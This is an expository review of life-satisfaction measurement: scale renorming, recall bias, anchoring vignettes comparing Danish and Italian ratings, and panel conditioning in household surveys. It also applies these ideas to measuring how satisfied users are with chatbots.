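If losing a job lowers latent satisfaction by 1 point and also lowers k by 0.3 points, the score falls by only 0.7. The raw scores would then understate the harm of unemployment. Kaiser finds that unemployment and widowhood have particularly strong effects on scale use, so their estimated effects most need correcting.

Even so, the shifts are generally too small to change the sign or statistical significance of an estimate. A researcher who wants to know whether unemployment lowers satisfaction would get the same answer with or without the correction. But a government choosing between, say, a jobs programme and support for the bereaved needs to know the size of each effect, and an estimate can keep its sign and significance and still be a third too small.

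Kaiser's result also doesn't contradict the large rescaling that Prati and Senik infer for the United States. He estimates how events change the way people use the scale. A slow stretch in everyone's scale would affect people who lost their jobs and people who kept them almost equally. The estimated effect of unemployment would therefore barely change from one year to the next, even if the stretch became large over several decades.

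Kaiser's correction starts from answers that give only the direction of a change. Someone who has got over a cold and someone who has left an unhappy marriage can both say "more satisfied". To convert such answers into points, an analyst has to assume how large a change must be before people mention it, and how changes of different sizes are distributed. Prati and Senik therefore used recalled scores for their American series.

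### Whether happy people remember a worse past

In their 2020 paper, Prati and Senik explain the same British answers in the opposite way. They assume that each person's scale is stable from year to year, and treat the mismatch between the two questions as an error of memory. In their model,

recalled satisfaction = past satisfaction + θ × present satisfaction + random error

If θ is negative, satisfied people remember the past as worse than it was, and so exaggerate their improvement.

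The results fit this well. Prati and Senik estimate the answers of an employed, married woman of average age and income who gives the same satisfaction score in both years. If she answered 6 both times, she has a 34% chance of saying she is more satisfied than a year ago, and less than a 5% chance of saying she is less satisfied. If she answered 3 both times, the chances are almost exactly reversed.

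The scale's upper limit can't explain this pattern. Someone who answered 7 last year and is now more satisfied can't give a higher number, but people who answer 5 can, and they also overstate their improvement more often than people who answer 4. Rising incomes also don't explain why the people who overstated their improvement were more satisfied. Chance errors in the scores should produce the opposite pattern, because someone whose present score is too low by accident will appear to have improved less than she says.

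Renorming could still account for part of it. People near the top of the scale may be more likely to have had a good year, and their standards may have risen with their satisfaction, as Kaiser's results suggest. But for renorming to explain all of it, satisfied people would have to keep becoming more satisfied, and dissatisfied people less satisfied, without their scores showing it. That could happen for a year or two, but it is hard to believe as a general description of people's lives.

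The published version, Prati and Senik's *Feeling Good Is Feeling Better*, reports the same asymmetry in surveys of more than 60,000 adults in Britain, France, Germany and the United States. In an interview for the Association for Psychological Science's *Was I Happy Then?*, the two economists described it as "a certain confusion between feeling happy and feeling better".

Health researchers see this problem when patients rate how much they have improved since treatment began. Geoffrey Norman and his colleagues pointed out that such ratings often follow the patient's present state more closely than any change in it. Researchers can easily check for this if they also measured patients' health at the start. A rating of change should correlate equally strongly with the first and last measurements, but in opposite directions, provided the two measurements vary equally. For example, if the two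 measurements have a correlation of 0.5, an accurate rating of change has a correlation of 0.5 with the last and −0.5 with the first. If the correlation with the first is close to zero, patients are mostly reporting how they are now.

### The case for asking anyway

Kaiser and Prati nevertheless recommend that surveys include questions about change. They tested whether the answers match what has happened in people's lives, using 15 kinds of event in the British panel, such as bereavement, redundancy and buying a house. The events explained more than 5% of the variation in direct answers about change, over ten times the share they explained for differences between yearly scores.

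Kaiser and Prati then interviewed 1,006 people online in February 2023 and again a year later. This time people could rate how much their satisfaction had changed, from −3 to +3. Thirty kinds of event explained about four times as much of the variation in these ratings as in the score differences. The advantage was clear for satisfaction with health, income and work, but small for housing and romantic life.

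People who said they were more satisfied with their income than a year ago were earning £350 a month more on average, while those who said they were less satisfied were earning £80 less. Differences between yearly satisfaction scores distinguished less clearly between people whose income had risen and people whose income had fallen.

People may infer their feelings from what has happened to them, an objection that also applies to Prati and Senik's reconstructed scores. Kaiser and Prati concede that this is plausible, but reply that people could do the same when they rate their present satisfaction. They also asked about satisfaction before events, so that the list of events would not prompt the answers. These replies only partly answer the objection. A recent widow will remember her husband's death without seeing a list. People also have only memory and inference to go on when they rate last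 year, whereas they can consult how they feel when they rate the present.

Mood on the day of the survey seems to be a smaller problem. Kaiser and Prati asked people at the start of each survey whether they were having a typical, good or bad day. In the yearly study, the answers correlated at 0.12 with reported change and at 0.17 with the ordinary satisfaction score. So the bias that Prati and Senik found probably comes more from people's general satisfaction than from their mood that day.

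Direct questions about change are less reliable in one respect. When Kaiser and Prati repeated their questions a few minutes later, the correlation between first and second answers was 0.87 for satisfaction scores and 0.81 for reports of change. They want researchers to ask both questions, since only the ordinary score describes how satisfied people are now.

### Adding up the years

Errors accumulate when yearly comparisons are added up into a long history of satisfaction, as they do in the American series. This happens even if the errors are random. Ten independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.5 add up to one with a standard deviation of about 1.6. Subtracting the first yearly score from the last involves only two random errors, however long the period, but the difference also includes all the renorming in between.

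The answers also give the direction of a change but not its size, so counting them can mislead. A man who is slightly more satisfied three years in a row and then loses his wife has three answers of "more" and one of "less", and a count would suggest that he is better off than when he started. A count could mislead about a whole country too. British panel members' satisfaction scores fell slightly more often than they rose, yet people said "more satisfied" in 25% of interviews and "less satisfied" in 17%.

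Someone whose priorities change can accurately report an improvement two years in a row and still end up where she started. Suppose the nurse rates her work 5 and her free time 8 while she is on temporary contracts. The permanent post changes these ratings to 8 and 5. She cares mostly about work at that point, so she says she is more satisfied than a year ago. A year later she returns to temporary contracts, and the ratings go back to 5 and 8. By then she cares mostly about free time, so she again says she is more satisfied. Yet her work and free time are exactly as good as they were at the start, and if an interviewer asked her to compare the third year directly with the first, she would say "about the same".

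A single comparison over a long period avoids these problems, though it relies more on memory. In 2016, interviewers for the German household panel showed people nine pictures of how satisfaction might have developed over the previous ten years, and asked which fitted best. Prati and Senik concluded that people remember the overall course of their satisfaction correctly but misremember individual years. However, a picture, like the word "more", doesn't show how large the change was.

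### Two chatbot answers on one screen

Panel members have to rely on memory to compare their lives now with their lives a year ago. Chatbot developers don't, because they can show a person two answers to the same question side by side and ask which is better. The two answers can even come from last year's version and the new one, if the developers saved the old answer.

Renorming largely cancels in such a comparison. Suppose the person judges each answer by its quality, q, minus a standard, a. The difference between her judgments is

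(q_A − a) − (q_B − a) = q_A − q_B

so a stricter standard lowers both judgments equally and doesn't change her choice. Stretching the scale doesn't change the order either. Changed priorities still can, because someone who has come to value short answers may now pick the one she would have rejected a year ago.

The standard cancels, but so does the level of satisfaction. Analysts often turn many such choices into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, in which each chatbot has a strength, s, and the chance that people prefer A to B is

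P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

If people choose A 60% of the time, A's strength is about 0.4 higher than B's. Adding 5 to both strengths leaves the 60% unchanged, so we can't tell from the choices whether users are delighted with both chatbots or can barely tolerate either.

A company could therefore release a series of versions, with users preferring each one to the last, and still not know whether those users are becoming more satisfied. They may get used to each improvement within weeks, and a choice made in one sitting cannot show this. To measure satisfaction, the company would also have to ask users for ratings, and it would then face the same uncertainty about their reporting function as researchers who study yearly satisfaction scores.

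## Using fixed descriptions to compare Danish and Italian life satisfaction

In a survey of older Europeans from 2006 and 2007, more than 90% of Danes said they were satisfied or very satisfied with their lives, compared with slightly more than 60% of Italians. Danes may be more satisfied, or they may use the word "satisfied" more freely. Asking people whether their lives have improved can't tell us which, because they can only compare their lives with their own past. But Danes and Italians can both rate the same description of another person's life.

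*Do Danes and Italians Rate Life Satisfaction in the Same Way?* (Angelini, Cavapozzi and colleagues, working paper 2011, final version 2014) uses life satisfaction ratings from 5,606 people aged 50 and over in ten countries. Respondents rated their own lives on a five-point scale from "very dissatisfied" to "very satisfied", then rated the lives of two imaginary people on the same scale.

Anchoring vignettes are fixed descriptions of people, such as John and Carry. John is 63. His wife died two years ago and he still thinks about her a lot, though his children and grandchildren visit regularly. He can make ends meet but has no money for extras, and heart problems have recently forced him to stop working. Carry is a 72-year-old widow with about €1,100 a month after tax, adjusted for local prices. She owns her house, plays bridge twice a week and goes on holiday with friends, but arthritis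 makes gardening painful.

The Danes also rated the imaginary people as more satisfied than the Italians did. Nearly 80% of Danes thought Carry was satisfied or very satisfied, compared with 50% to 60% of Italians and fewer than 40% of the French. More than 20% of Danes said the same of John, but fewer than 10% of Italians did.

### Placing a rating among the vignettes

King, Murray and colleagues (2004) introduced the method in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* for questions that people interpret differently, such as those about political freedom. In the simplest version, the researcher puts the vignettes in order, with John below Carry, and records only where each person's own rating falls among their ratings of the vignettes. Two vignettes give five possible places: below John, level with him, between the two, level with Carry,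 and above her.

Suppose, with invented ratings from 0 to 10, that Mette in Denmark and Paolo in Italy both rate their lives 7:

| | Own life | John | Carry | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mette | 7 | 5 | 8 | Between John and Carry |
| Paolo | 7 | 3 | 6 | Above Carry |

If Carry's satisfaction is a fixed point, Paolo is more satisfied than Mette, although they gave the same score. The method doesn't show by how much. It also can't rank Paolo against somebody else who comes out above Carry, or clearly place a person who rates John above Carry.

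King and colleagues also offer a statistical model, which saves money because not everyone has to answer the vignettes. Angelini and colleagues use this version. It treats latent satisfaction, h, as a continuous quantity and gives each person four thresholds, τ₁ to τ₄, where one answer changes to the next. Someone calls her own life "satisfied" if

τ₃ < h ≤ τ₄

and says the same of Carry if

τ₃ < θ + error ≤ τ₄

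Here θ is Carry's satisfaction, which the model assumes is the same for every reader. The thresholds can differ with a person's country, age, health and other characteristics. If Danes call Carry satisfied more often than Italians do, the analyst concludes that τ₃ is lower in Denmark. The analyst then uses the same thresholds to work out h from people's answers about themselves.

The median τ₃ was −1.00 for Danes and −0.27 for Italians. The unit is the standard deviation of satisfaction among people with the same recorded circumstances. Someone at −0.6 would therefore answer "satisfied" in Denmark but "neither satisfied, nor dissatisfied" in Italy. All four Italian thresholds were 0.7 to 1.2 units higher than the Danish ones, so the Italian scale looks like the Danish scale shifted up, with little stretching.

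### The Danish lead after correction

Without the correction, Denmark ranked first of the ten countries and Italy last, with a gap of 1.08 units. The correction reduced the gap to 0.13, which was no longer statistically significant. The Netherlands then ranked first, Denmark fifth, Italy ninth and the Czech Republic last.

Both gaps are between Danes and Italians of similar age, health, wealth and family situation, so the corrected result means that a Dane and an Italian in similar circumstances are about equally satisfied. The average Dane could still be more satisfied than the average Italian if, for example, Danes are healthier.

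Angelini and colleagues also estimated how people would have answered with another country's thresholds. With Danish thresholds, more than 95% of respondents in every country would have called themselves satisfied or very satisfied. With Italian thresholds, the Polish share would have dropped from about 96% to 60%.

The corrected ranking agrees better with the Human Development Index, which combines life expectancy, education and income: the rank correlation rose from 0.58 to 0.90. But eight of the ten countries were within 0.02 points of each other on the index, so their order on it means little, and the higher correlation is weaker support for the correction than it seems.

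### Do people read the vignettes alike?

The correction depends on two assumptions. Vignette equivalence means that everyone reads a vignette as describing the same level of satisfaction. Response consistency means that people rate themselves by the same standard they use for the vignettes.

Vignette equivalence could easily fail for John. A Dane who reads that he had to stop working may imagine him with generous sick pay, while an Italian may imagine him depending on his children. The Dane would then rate John higher because the imagined life is better, but the correction would wrongly attribute the higher rating to a looser use of "satisfied". The correction removes about 0.95 units of the Danish lead. If half of that came from Danes imagining better lives for John and Carry, the true lead would be about 0.6.

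Angelini and colleagues reply that vignette ratings do not vary with the generosity of a country's welfare state. Sweden, like Denmark, has a generous one, but Swedes rated the vignettes more like the French and Italians did. Angelini and colleagues also say that Poles and Czechs rated John and Carry higher than Danes did, but their own figures for Carry put Denmark well ahead of every other country. The Swedish ratings are therefore better evidence for their reply.

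In one formal test by Angelini and colleagues, about 92% of respondents ordered John and Carry in line with the overall ranking, and no country fell below 88%. But people can agree that Carry is better off than John and still disagree about how satisfied either of them is. In another test, the researchers estimated the model separately for Protestant, Catholic and formerly communist countries, always with Germany as the comparison. Denmark's position relative to Germany hardly changed. But if Danes imagine a better life for Carry than Germans do, both estimates of Denmark's position contain the same error.

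To test response consistency, they looked at respondents who resembled John. The correlation between these respondents' ratings of their own lives and their ratings of his rose from 0.09 for a loose match to 0.80 for the closest, though the sample for the closest match was very small. A high correlation also doesn't show that the two ratings were equal. If every widower rated himself one point above John, the correlation would be perfect, but they would be using different standards for themselves and for him.

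However, Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023) report in their review, *From Happiness Data to Economic Conclusions*, that formal tests have generally rejected the two assumptions, but that the correction may still improve the estimates. In a study described by Angelini and colleagues, van Soest and colleagues compared people's ratings of their drinking with the number of drinks they had, and found that vignettes brought the two closer together.

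The economist Angus Deaton objects that people may differ in how much they empathize with the person described. This could affect a result by Montgomery (2022). Women usually report higher life satisfaction than men, but Montgomery found that they also rated the vignettes higher, and that after correcting for this their satisfaction was lower than men's. If women rated the vignettes higher out of sympathy, they may not be more lenient about their own lives.

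### Rating the same imaginary person a year later

Repeated vignettes could also show whether one person's scale has moved. Suppose the nurse who answered 7 in two successive years also rated two vignettes each time, on a scale that allows half points. In the first year she gave them 4 and 8. Her second-year ratings could point to different explanations:

| Vignettes, second year | What happened to her scale | Her second 7, on the first year's scale |
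|---|---|---|
| 4 and 8 | Nothing | 7 |
| 3 and 7 | It shifted up by one point | 8 |
| 3.5 and 7 | Each step grew by a factor of 1.14 | 8 |

Two vignettes are needed because a shift and a stretch of the scale can produce the same rating of a single vignette. The distance between the two ratings gives the size of a step, d = (8 − 4) / (7 − 3.5) ≈ 1.14 in the last row, and either rating then gives the bottom of the scale, k. Unlike the then-test, this method doesn't require her to remember how she felt a year ago.

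The method can fail if a respondent comes to see the described life as worse than she did before. Suppose one vignette describes a nurse on temporary contracts. A respondent who has since gained a permanent post may now think that anyone would be miserable without one, and rate the vignette lower even though she uses the scale the same way.

This makes it very hard to tell adaptation from renorming. If the nurse imagines how she would now feel living the described life, her higher standard lowers her rating of it under either explanation. Vignettes can separate the two explanations only if she rates the described nurse by that nurse's expectations instead of her own.

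The facts in a vignette can also become outdated. An income of €1,100 a month bought more in 2006 than it does now, so Carry would seem poorer to a reader today even if nobody's standards had changed.

Memory causes the opposite error. If the nurse remembers rating the vignettes 4 and 8 and repeats those numbers to be consistent, her scale will look stable even if it has moved. Changing the names and details would make the vignettes harder to recognize, but the researcher couldn't be sure that the new versions describe lives as good as those in the originals.

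### Rating circles instead of lives

Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, use pictures to avoid some of these problems. They asked American online workers to rate, from 0 to 100, how dark a grey circle was, how curvy a line was and how large a region was on a map of an invented continent. The workers also rated short vignettes on memory, crime and access to information. Benjamin and colleagues call all of these calibration questions because the right answer should be the same for everyone. Their main analysis covers 3,358 people, who each answered 18 such questions.

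Suppose, with invented numbers, that the average person rates three circles 30, 50 and 70, while one woman rates them 40, 55 and 70. If she uses the scale the same way when she rates her life, her 40 corresponds to an average person's 30, but her 70 needs no correction. Benjamin and colleagues found a similar pattern between groups of people, whose use of the scale differed little around 70 and more around 55. Average life satisfaction was near 70, so correcting for these differences barely changed its relationship with characteristics such as age and income. Correction changed several of the relationships for anxiety, which averaged near 55 on a scale from most to least anxious.

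They checked the method with people's height. Respondents gave their height in feet and inches and also rated it from 0 to 100. If the ratings followed actual height perfectly, the standardized relationship between the two would be 1. It was 0.49 before correction and 0.85 after. For weight, it rose from 0.40 to 0.91.

People's ratings of the circles correlated more weakly with their ratings of their own lives (0.12) than their ratings of the vignettes did (0.39). This may be because life vignettes capture how people use a scale for life questions in particular, or because people fill the gaps in a vignette with details from their own lives. The wording did not seem to matter much, since vignettes about "your" life and vignettes about other people's lives gave nearly identical correlations.

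Benjamin and colleagues estimate that about three fifths of the differences in scale use are general, affecting all kinds of questions. The rest are specific to a subject, as the nurse's renorming probably is. A permanent post may change her idea of a good working life, but probably not her idea of a dark circle. Ratings of pictures could therefore fail to reveal this kind of renorming at all.

The researchers also asked 2,472 people the same 18 questions a second time, typically about seven weeks later. About 89% of the variation in how widely people spread their ratings was lasting, but only 55% of the variation in how high they rated everything was. Economists who follow the same people over time often treat each person's scale as fixed. These results suggest that a person's scale can move noticeably within two months, though this movement could come from mood and need not add up to a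 slow drift over years.

Benjamin and colleagues leave it to future work to study hedonic adaptation after correcting for scale use. Evaluating the paper for The Unjournal, Kaiser called the method a major innovation but wanted more diverse and reliable samples.

### How people choose a number

In *What Cognitive Interviews Reveal about Life Satisfaction Measurement*, Fabian, Kaiser and colleagues took the more direct approach of asking 100 people in Britain to rate their lives and then questioning them at length about how they had arrived at the number.

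Many people never answer above about 8, because they think life could always be better in some way. Fabian and colleagues thought that some people who answered 8 were as satisfied as those who answered 10 but used the scale more strictly. This was the interviewers' impression, but vignettes could test it, because someone who reserves 10 for a perfect life should also rate an imaginary person with an excellent life below 10.

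Vignettes would help less with another difference, the period of life people had in mind. Some people rated their lives at that moment, while others, especially older people, rated their whole lives so far. Some of the older people said they would give a lower number if they considered only the present, because their health was failing or their friends were dying. If a man switches from rating his present life to rating his whole life as he ages, his score can stay flat while his present life gets worse. This change in how he understands the question is called reconceptualization, and it need not affect his rating of Carry.

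The clearest case of renorming was a woman with severe long COVID who rated her life 7. She could work part time again and walk her dog for 20 minutes. An 8 would have meant working full time and walking up a hill, and a 10 would have meant running a local half marathon. She thought she had also been a 7 or 8 in 2019, when she regularly ran half marathons and would have needed to finish her doctorate to reach a 9 or 10. She told the interviewers that her life was now much less satisfying than in 2019 and that the two scales were "totally different".

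Her account relies on memory, like a then-test, but she could also say what each step meant to her in both periods instead of only giving a second number. A vignette from 2019 could have helped confirm her account. If she had then given a low rating to someone who works part time and can walk for only 20 minutes, and now gave that person a 7, we would know without relying on her memory that her judgment of such a life had changed. But she might now believe that such a life is more satisfying than she used to imagine, so we still couldn't be sure that only her use of the scale had changed.

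Few interviewees described their own scale as evenly spaced, which also raises doubts about whether people space the numbers evenly. *Measuring the unmeasurable?* (2025) found only mild departures from even spacing in its experiments, so people may space the numbers more evenly than their descriptions suggest. When the researchers recalculated more than 30,000 published results assuming such mild departures, effects rarely changed direction, but comparisons of their sizes became unreliable.

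### Fixed answers in chatbot ratings

A company could use the same idea to check whether its raters' standards have moved, by saving some good and bad chatbot answers and mixing them in with new ones every month. Re-running fixed tests on a chatbot would instead show whether the chatbot has changed.

Suppose a chatbot's new answers average 4.2 stars in both January and December, while the average for the saved answers falls from 3.8 to 3.4. The new answers were rated 0.4 stars higher than the saved ones in January and 0.8 stars higher in December. If the raters' scale has only shifted, the chatbot has improved by 0.4 stars, even though the average rating of its new answers hasn't changed. Using saved answers of different quality would also show whether the scale had stretched.

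The saved answers should be ones that don't go out of date, such as explanations of long division. Raters also shouldn't recognize them, which is easier to ensure with a large stock of answers than with two memorable descriptions of widowed people. But the uncertainty about adaptation remains, because people who have got used to better answers may find the old ones less satisfying to read. If the company attributes the whole fall in ratings of the old answers to renorming, it will infer an increase in satisfaction that its users do not feel. Comparing answers side by side has the same limitation.

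Ratings of a whole service are harder to anchor, since a customer can't use last year's version for six months before rating this year's. She could rate a description of last year's version, but she might imagine it differently from other customers, just as readers may interpret the descriptions of John and Carry differently.

Benjamin and colleagues compared ratings of subjects such as height, weight, air quality and crime with objective measures, and found that the two agreed better after correction. This is encouraging, although the study did not cover products or chatbots. *Anchoring Vignettes* (2009), a guide on Gary King's website, mentions using public records to check what people say about voting. Some product ratings could be checked in a similar way. For example, a company could compare programmers' ratings of AI-written code with whether the code passes its tests. If the ratings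 fall while the share of code that passes stays the same, the programmers may have become stricter, or they may care about something the tests don't measure.

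## What repeated questioning does to answers in the German household panel

Vignettes and saved chatbot answers can show that people use a scale differently from before, but not why. One possible cause is the survey itself, because people may answer a question differently once they have answered it before. Survey researchers call this panel conditioning. It could affect any satisfaction score that the same people give repeatedly.

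The German Socio-Economic Panel has interviewed the same households every year since 1984 and asks people to rate their satisfaction with life from 0 to 10. Wooden and Li, in *Panel Conditioning and Subjective Well-being*, describe an early analysis that found far fewer 9s and 10s in the fourth year than in the first. A survey that asked new people almost the same question each time showed no such change. Because of discrepancies like this, Van Landeghem (2012) asked in *Panel Conditioning and Self-Reported Satisfaction* whether the panel's scores were falling because Germans' lives had changed or because respondents had more experience of being interviewed.

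### Comparing newcomers with experienced members

Adding the number of past interviews to a statistical model of satisfaction is not enough to isolate the effect of repeated questioning, because a panel member's age, the calendar year and her interview count all rise by one each year. If her scores fall steadily, a model cannot separate their effects without a further assumption, such as that nothing changed in the country between the first two years. Statistical software often makes such an assumption automatically. Van Landeghem (2013), in a revised *Panel Conditioning and Self-reported Satisfaction*, analysed the same West German data twice with different assumptions of this kind. The estimated effect of interview experience spanned 2.6 points in one analysis and 0.9 in the other.

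The solution is to compare people who answer in the same year but have different amounts of experience with the survey. The German panel added new samples in 1998, 2000 and 2006, and the Swiss Household Panel added one in 2004. A recession affects newcomers and experienced members alike, so it should not create a gap between them.

Dropout could create one, however. People with low satisfaction are more likely to leave a panel, so those who remain after ten years are a relatively satisfied group. This should make experienced members score higher than newcomers. Van Landeghem (2014), in *A Test Based on Panel Refreshments for Panel Conditioning*, found that they scored lower, and that the gap grew when he counted only newcomers who would stay for at least three more years. After adjustment for age, education, work and marital status, newcomers scored higher by:

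| | All newcomers | Newcomers who stayed |
|---|---|---|
| West Germany, 1998 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| West Germany, 2000 | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| West Germany, 2006 | 0.49 | 0.57 |
| East Germany, 1998 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| East Germany, 2000 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| East Germany, 2006 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Switzerland, 2004 | 0.18 | 0.22 |

The correction assumes that dropout worked much the same way in old and new samples. That is a strong assumption for West Germany in 1998, when many of the experienced members had joined 14 years earlier.

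Van Landeghem also estimated how the effect builds up. Compared with people who had answered at least six times, West Germans scored 0.49 points higher at their first interview, 0.38 at their second, 0.29 at their third, 0.21 at their fourth and 0.18 at their fifth. Wooden and Li cite a larger difference, around 0.6 points, from the 2012 version of Van Landeghem's work. In Switzerland the gap was only 0.23 at the first interview and had mostly disappeared by the third.

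These figures allow a rough check. Newcomers in 2000 should have scored about 0.2 points higher than the people who joined in 1998, who were then at their third interview, but the actual difference was 0.09. Newcomers in 2006 should have scored 0.49 points higher than the people who joined in 2000, and they did. The effect seems real, but its size in any one year is uncertain.

British data provide a cleaner comparison. The main sample of the UK Household Longitudinal Study was randomly divided into 24 monthly groups, which started between January 2009 and December 2010. In 2010, therefore, half the sample was answering for the second time and half for the first. *Stable Traits but Unstable Measures* (Van Landeghem, 2019) compared the halves, using about 12,000 people who took part in all five rounds. An extra interview lowered reported life satisfaction by 3% to 4% of a standard deviation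 in three of the four comparisons. The fourth estimate was also negative but could be due to chance. In West Germany, the drop from the first interview to the second was about 6% of a standard deviation.

The same two halves are compared every year, so a small lasting difference between them would look like panel conditioning. But the early half scored 5.210 out of 7 at its first interview and the later half 5.196, so any such difference probably works against the result.

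### How a gain can look like a loss

A change of a tenth of a point per interview sounds negligible. It can still reverse a trend, as the West German figures show if we apply them to a new panel in a country where true satisfaction either stays the same or rises by 0.05 points a year:

| Interview | Score change if satisfaction is constant | Score change if satisfaction rises |
|---|---|---|
| 2nd | −0.11 | −0.06 |
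| 3rd | −0.20 | −0.10 |
| 4th | −0.28 | −0.13 |
| 5th | −0.31 | −0.11 |

By the fifth year, people in the second country are 0.20 points more satisfied, but their average score has fallen by 0.11. The first country's drop of 0.3 points is about as large as the effect of becoming unemployed in Wooden and Li's Australian data.

Panel conditioning can also look like hedonic adaptation. If a woman marries after her first interview and becomes permanently 0.3 points more satisfied, her score will be 0.19 points higher at the second interview and back where it started by the fifth. The marriage will seem to have made her happier for only a few years. An analyst can avoid this mistake by comparing her with unmarried people who have given the same number of interviews.

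In the British data, satisfaction with life, health, income and leisure all seemed to change significantly between some years when Van Landeghem did not account for how often people had been interviewed. He found little or no change when he compared people who had been interviewed the same number of times. Employers can make a similar mistake. If one company surveys its staff regularly and another does so for the first time, the second may score higher only because its employees are new to the questions.

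Kassenboehmer and Haisken-DeNew (2012), in *Heresy or enlightenment*, argue that panel experience affects conclusions about ageing. The familiar midlife dip in life satisfaction disappeared from the German data once they controlled for panel experience and lasting differences between people, although the same methods show the dip in data covering more years.

Panel conditioning does not explain the Easterlin paradox, because both sides in that debate rely mainly on surveys that question new people each time.

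### The Australian disagreement

Wooden and Li studied 21,280 members of an Australian panel between 2001 and 2010 and found that repeated interviewing had almost no effect on average life satisfaction. The raw average fell by only 0.15 points between the first and tenth interviews. After they adjusted for dropout, age and circumstances, men scored 0.1 points lower at the tenth interview than at the first, which could be due to chance, and women if anything scored slightly higher. The estimated fall for men was twice as large without the adjustment for dropout, which is a good reason to distrust unadjusted declines in panel scores.

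Van Landeghem objects that Wooden and Li's model compares each person with herself over time, which makes it hard to separate the effect of age from the effect of repeated interviews. Age and interview count rise together for anyone who never misses a year, so the people who do miss one have a large influence on the result. Someone may miss an interview because of a divorce or an illness, and still be unhappy when she returns.

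Wooden and Li's check on whether Australia had changed is also consistent with a modest effect. A new sample in 2011 averaged 8.00, compared with 7.94 for the original sample in 2001, so people answering for the first time were slightly more satisfied than ten years earlier. Panel members' scores had drifted down over the same period. The difference is about 0.2 points. An effect of that size would be close to the Swiss one, but the panel members had also aged, and the newcomer comparisons are better evidence about averages.

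The Australian study shows more clearly that repeated questioning changes the spread of the answers. The share of people who gave a 10 fell from 19.3% at their first interview to 10.2% at their tenth. If all the missing 10s became 9s, this alone would lower the average by 0.09 points. People's scores also stayed closer to their own long-run average as the years went by.

A stretched scale would narrow the spread of answers in the same way. Before attributing the shrinking effects of life events in the German panel to stretching, researchers therefore have to rule out that respondents had simply become practised at answering.

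### Why answers change with practice

A panel member may learn to use the scale. On her first attempt she might call her life a 10 because nothing is wrong, and later save the 10 for something better. Wooden and Li describe British research in which a set of satisfaction questions gave more consistent results each time people answered it. The survey added these questions only in its seventh year, when most members were already used to being interviewed, so practice with the questions themselves seems to have mattered.

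People may also become franker. *The role of interviewer encounters in panel responses on life satisfaction* (Chadi, 2013) found that Germans reported higher satisfaction when an unfamiliar interviewer took over. *Third Person Effects in Interview Responses on Life Satisfaction*, also by Chadi, found higher scores when somebody else was in the room. Both results fit the idea that people hide dissatisfaction from those they don't know well or don't want to worry. *From Strangers to Acquaintances* (Kühne, 2018) used 31 years of the German panel and found that people who knew their interviewer better were less likely to give answers that make a good impression.

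But frankness towards an interviewer can't be the whole explanation. Chadi also found that the overall decline follows the number of years in the panel, not the number of meetings with one interviewer. In Britain, people filled in the satisfaction questions themselves, and their scores still fell. They may have come to trust the survey as a whole.

Wooden and Li reject frankness as an explanation for a different reason. They expect franker people to move away from the socially normal answer, which would spread the scores out, but the scores moved closer together. This argument depends on which score people think makes a good impression. If they think it is a 10, then admitting to an 8 brings them closer to the Australian average, and frankness would narrow the spread too.

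Learning and frankness change f, the reporting function, while reflection could change h, the satisfaction itself. Being asked about her life every year may lead someone to notice that she dislikes her job, and she may feel worse for having noticed or better for having left. Wooden and Li mention a study suggesting that repeated interviews about marriage may have improved couples' satisfaction with it. Van Landeghem cites experiments in which survey questions changed people's hygiene and savings. Scores that change for this reason are correct for the people in the panel but no longer represent everybody else.

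Some people may repeat their last answer to be consistent, which would hide gains and losses alike. Repetition would explain why scores settle around each person's own average, but not why the German average fell.

Tired or bored members may choose a number that seems normal without thinking about their lives, which would also narrow the spread of answers. Irritation could also lower the average. *I would really love to participate in your survey!* (Chadi, 2012) found lower reported life satisfaction among Germans who showed signs of aversion to the interview. The British data give less support to fatigue, because people skipped fewer satisfaction questions in later rounds, although the most tired members had presumably already left.

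The Australian panel also asks about symptoms of anxiety and low mood. By the ninth interview, women's mental health score was almost 5 points higher out of 100 than their circumstances would predict. This effect was larger than that of unemployment or a moderate disability. None of these mechanisms clearly explains why women's scores rose and men's did not. Women may have exaggerated their symptoms at first, as Wooden and Li suggest, or answering the questions may have helped them.

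### Prompts on a phone

An app can collect five answers from someone in a morning, which would take a yearly panel five years. With daily ratings, such as those in a chatbot trial, practice may stop changing people's answers within a week, but people can also remember their last answer much more easily. The yearly panels can't show how quickly conditioning builds up at this pace. In a laboratory experiment that Van Landeghem describes, students who took a depression questionnaire twice within a week reported fewer negative feelings the second time, but no change in positive ones. Completing it may have improved their mood, or they may have been less willing to admit to the same symptoms again.

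Missed prompts are a form of dropout that can vary from hour to hour. A user's satisfaction might be 8 in quiet hours and 5 in busy ones. If she has equally many of each, her true average is 6.5. If she answers 90% of the prompts in quiet hours and 50% in busy ones, the app records an average of 6.9. After a month she is tired of the prompts and answers only 20% of them in busy hours, but still 90% in quiet ones, so the recorded average rises to 7.5. An optimizer would register this as an improvement of more than half a point, although her days have not changed.

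Careless answers tend to hide change. If a third of users now tap their usual number without reading the question, a true gain of 0.6 points for everybody will appear as an average gain of 0.4. These answers also make scores look stable, so stability is weak evidence that people are answering carefully.

Research platforms that keep their users for years face these problems too. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us* (Higley, Burke and colleagues, 2025) describes POPROX, which sends subscribers a daily newsletter of Associated Press articles and lets researchers test different ways of choosing them. Subscribers rate their interest in 14 topics and can edit those ratings later. The system otherwise learns from the articles they click on, so it can recommend news every day without daily questions. But clicks are a poor measure of satisfaction, so researchers who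 want a satisfaction score still have to ask for one. Because researchers share a pool of subscribers, someone who is new to an experiment may already have practice answering its questions.

### What the remedies cost

In a rotating sample, each person answers a fixed number of times and then leaves, and new people join each round. If everyone is interviewed five times and a fifth of the sample is always at each stage, conditioning shifts the average by about the same amount every year, so it barely affects the trend. The level still depends on how many interviews people have had. The organizers have to replace a fifth of the sample each year, and they can't follow anyone's adaptation to a disability or a divorce for more than five rounds.

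A fresh control group lets researchers keep their long-standing members and measure the effect of panel experience directly, but detecting a small effect requires many newcomers. With answers as spread out as West Germany's, a researcher needs about 5,200 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 0.1 points, and about 210 for a gap of 0.5 points. When researchers don't need to follow individuals, Van Landeghem recommends questioning new people every time, which avoids conditioning.

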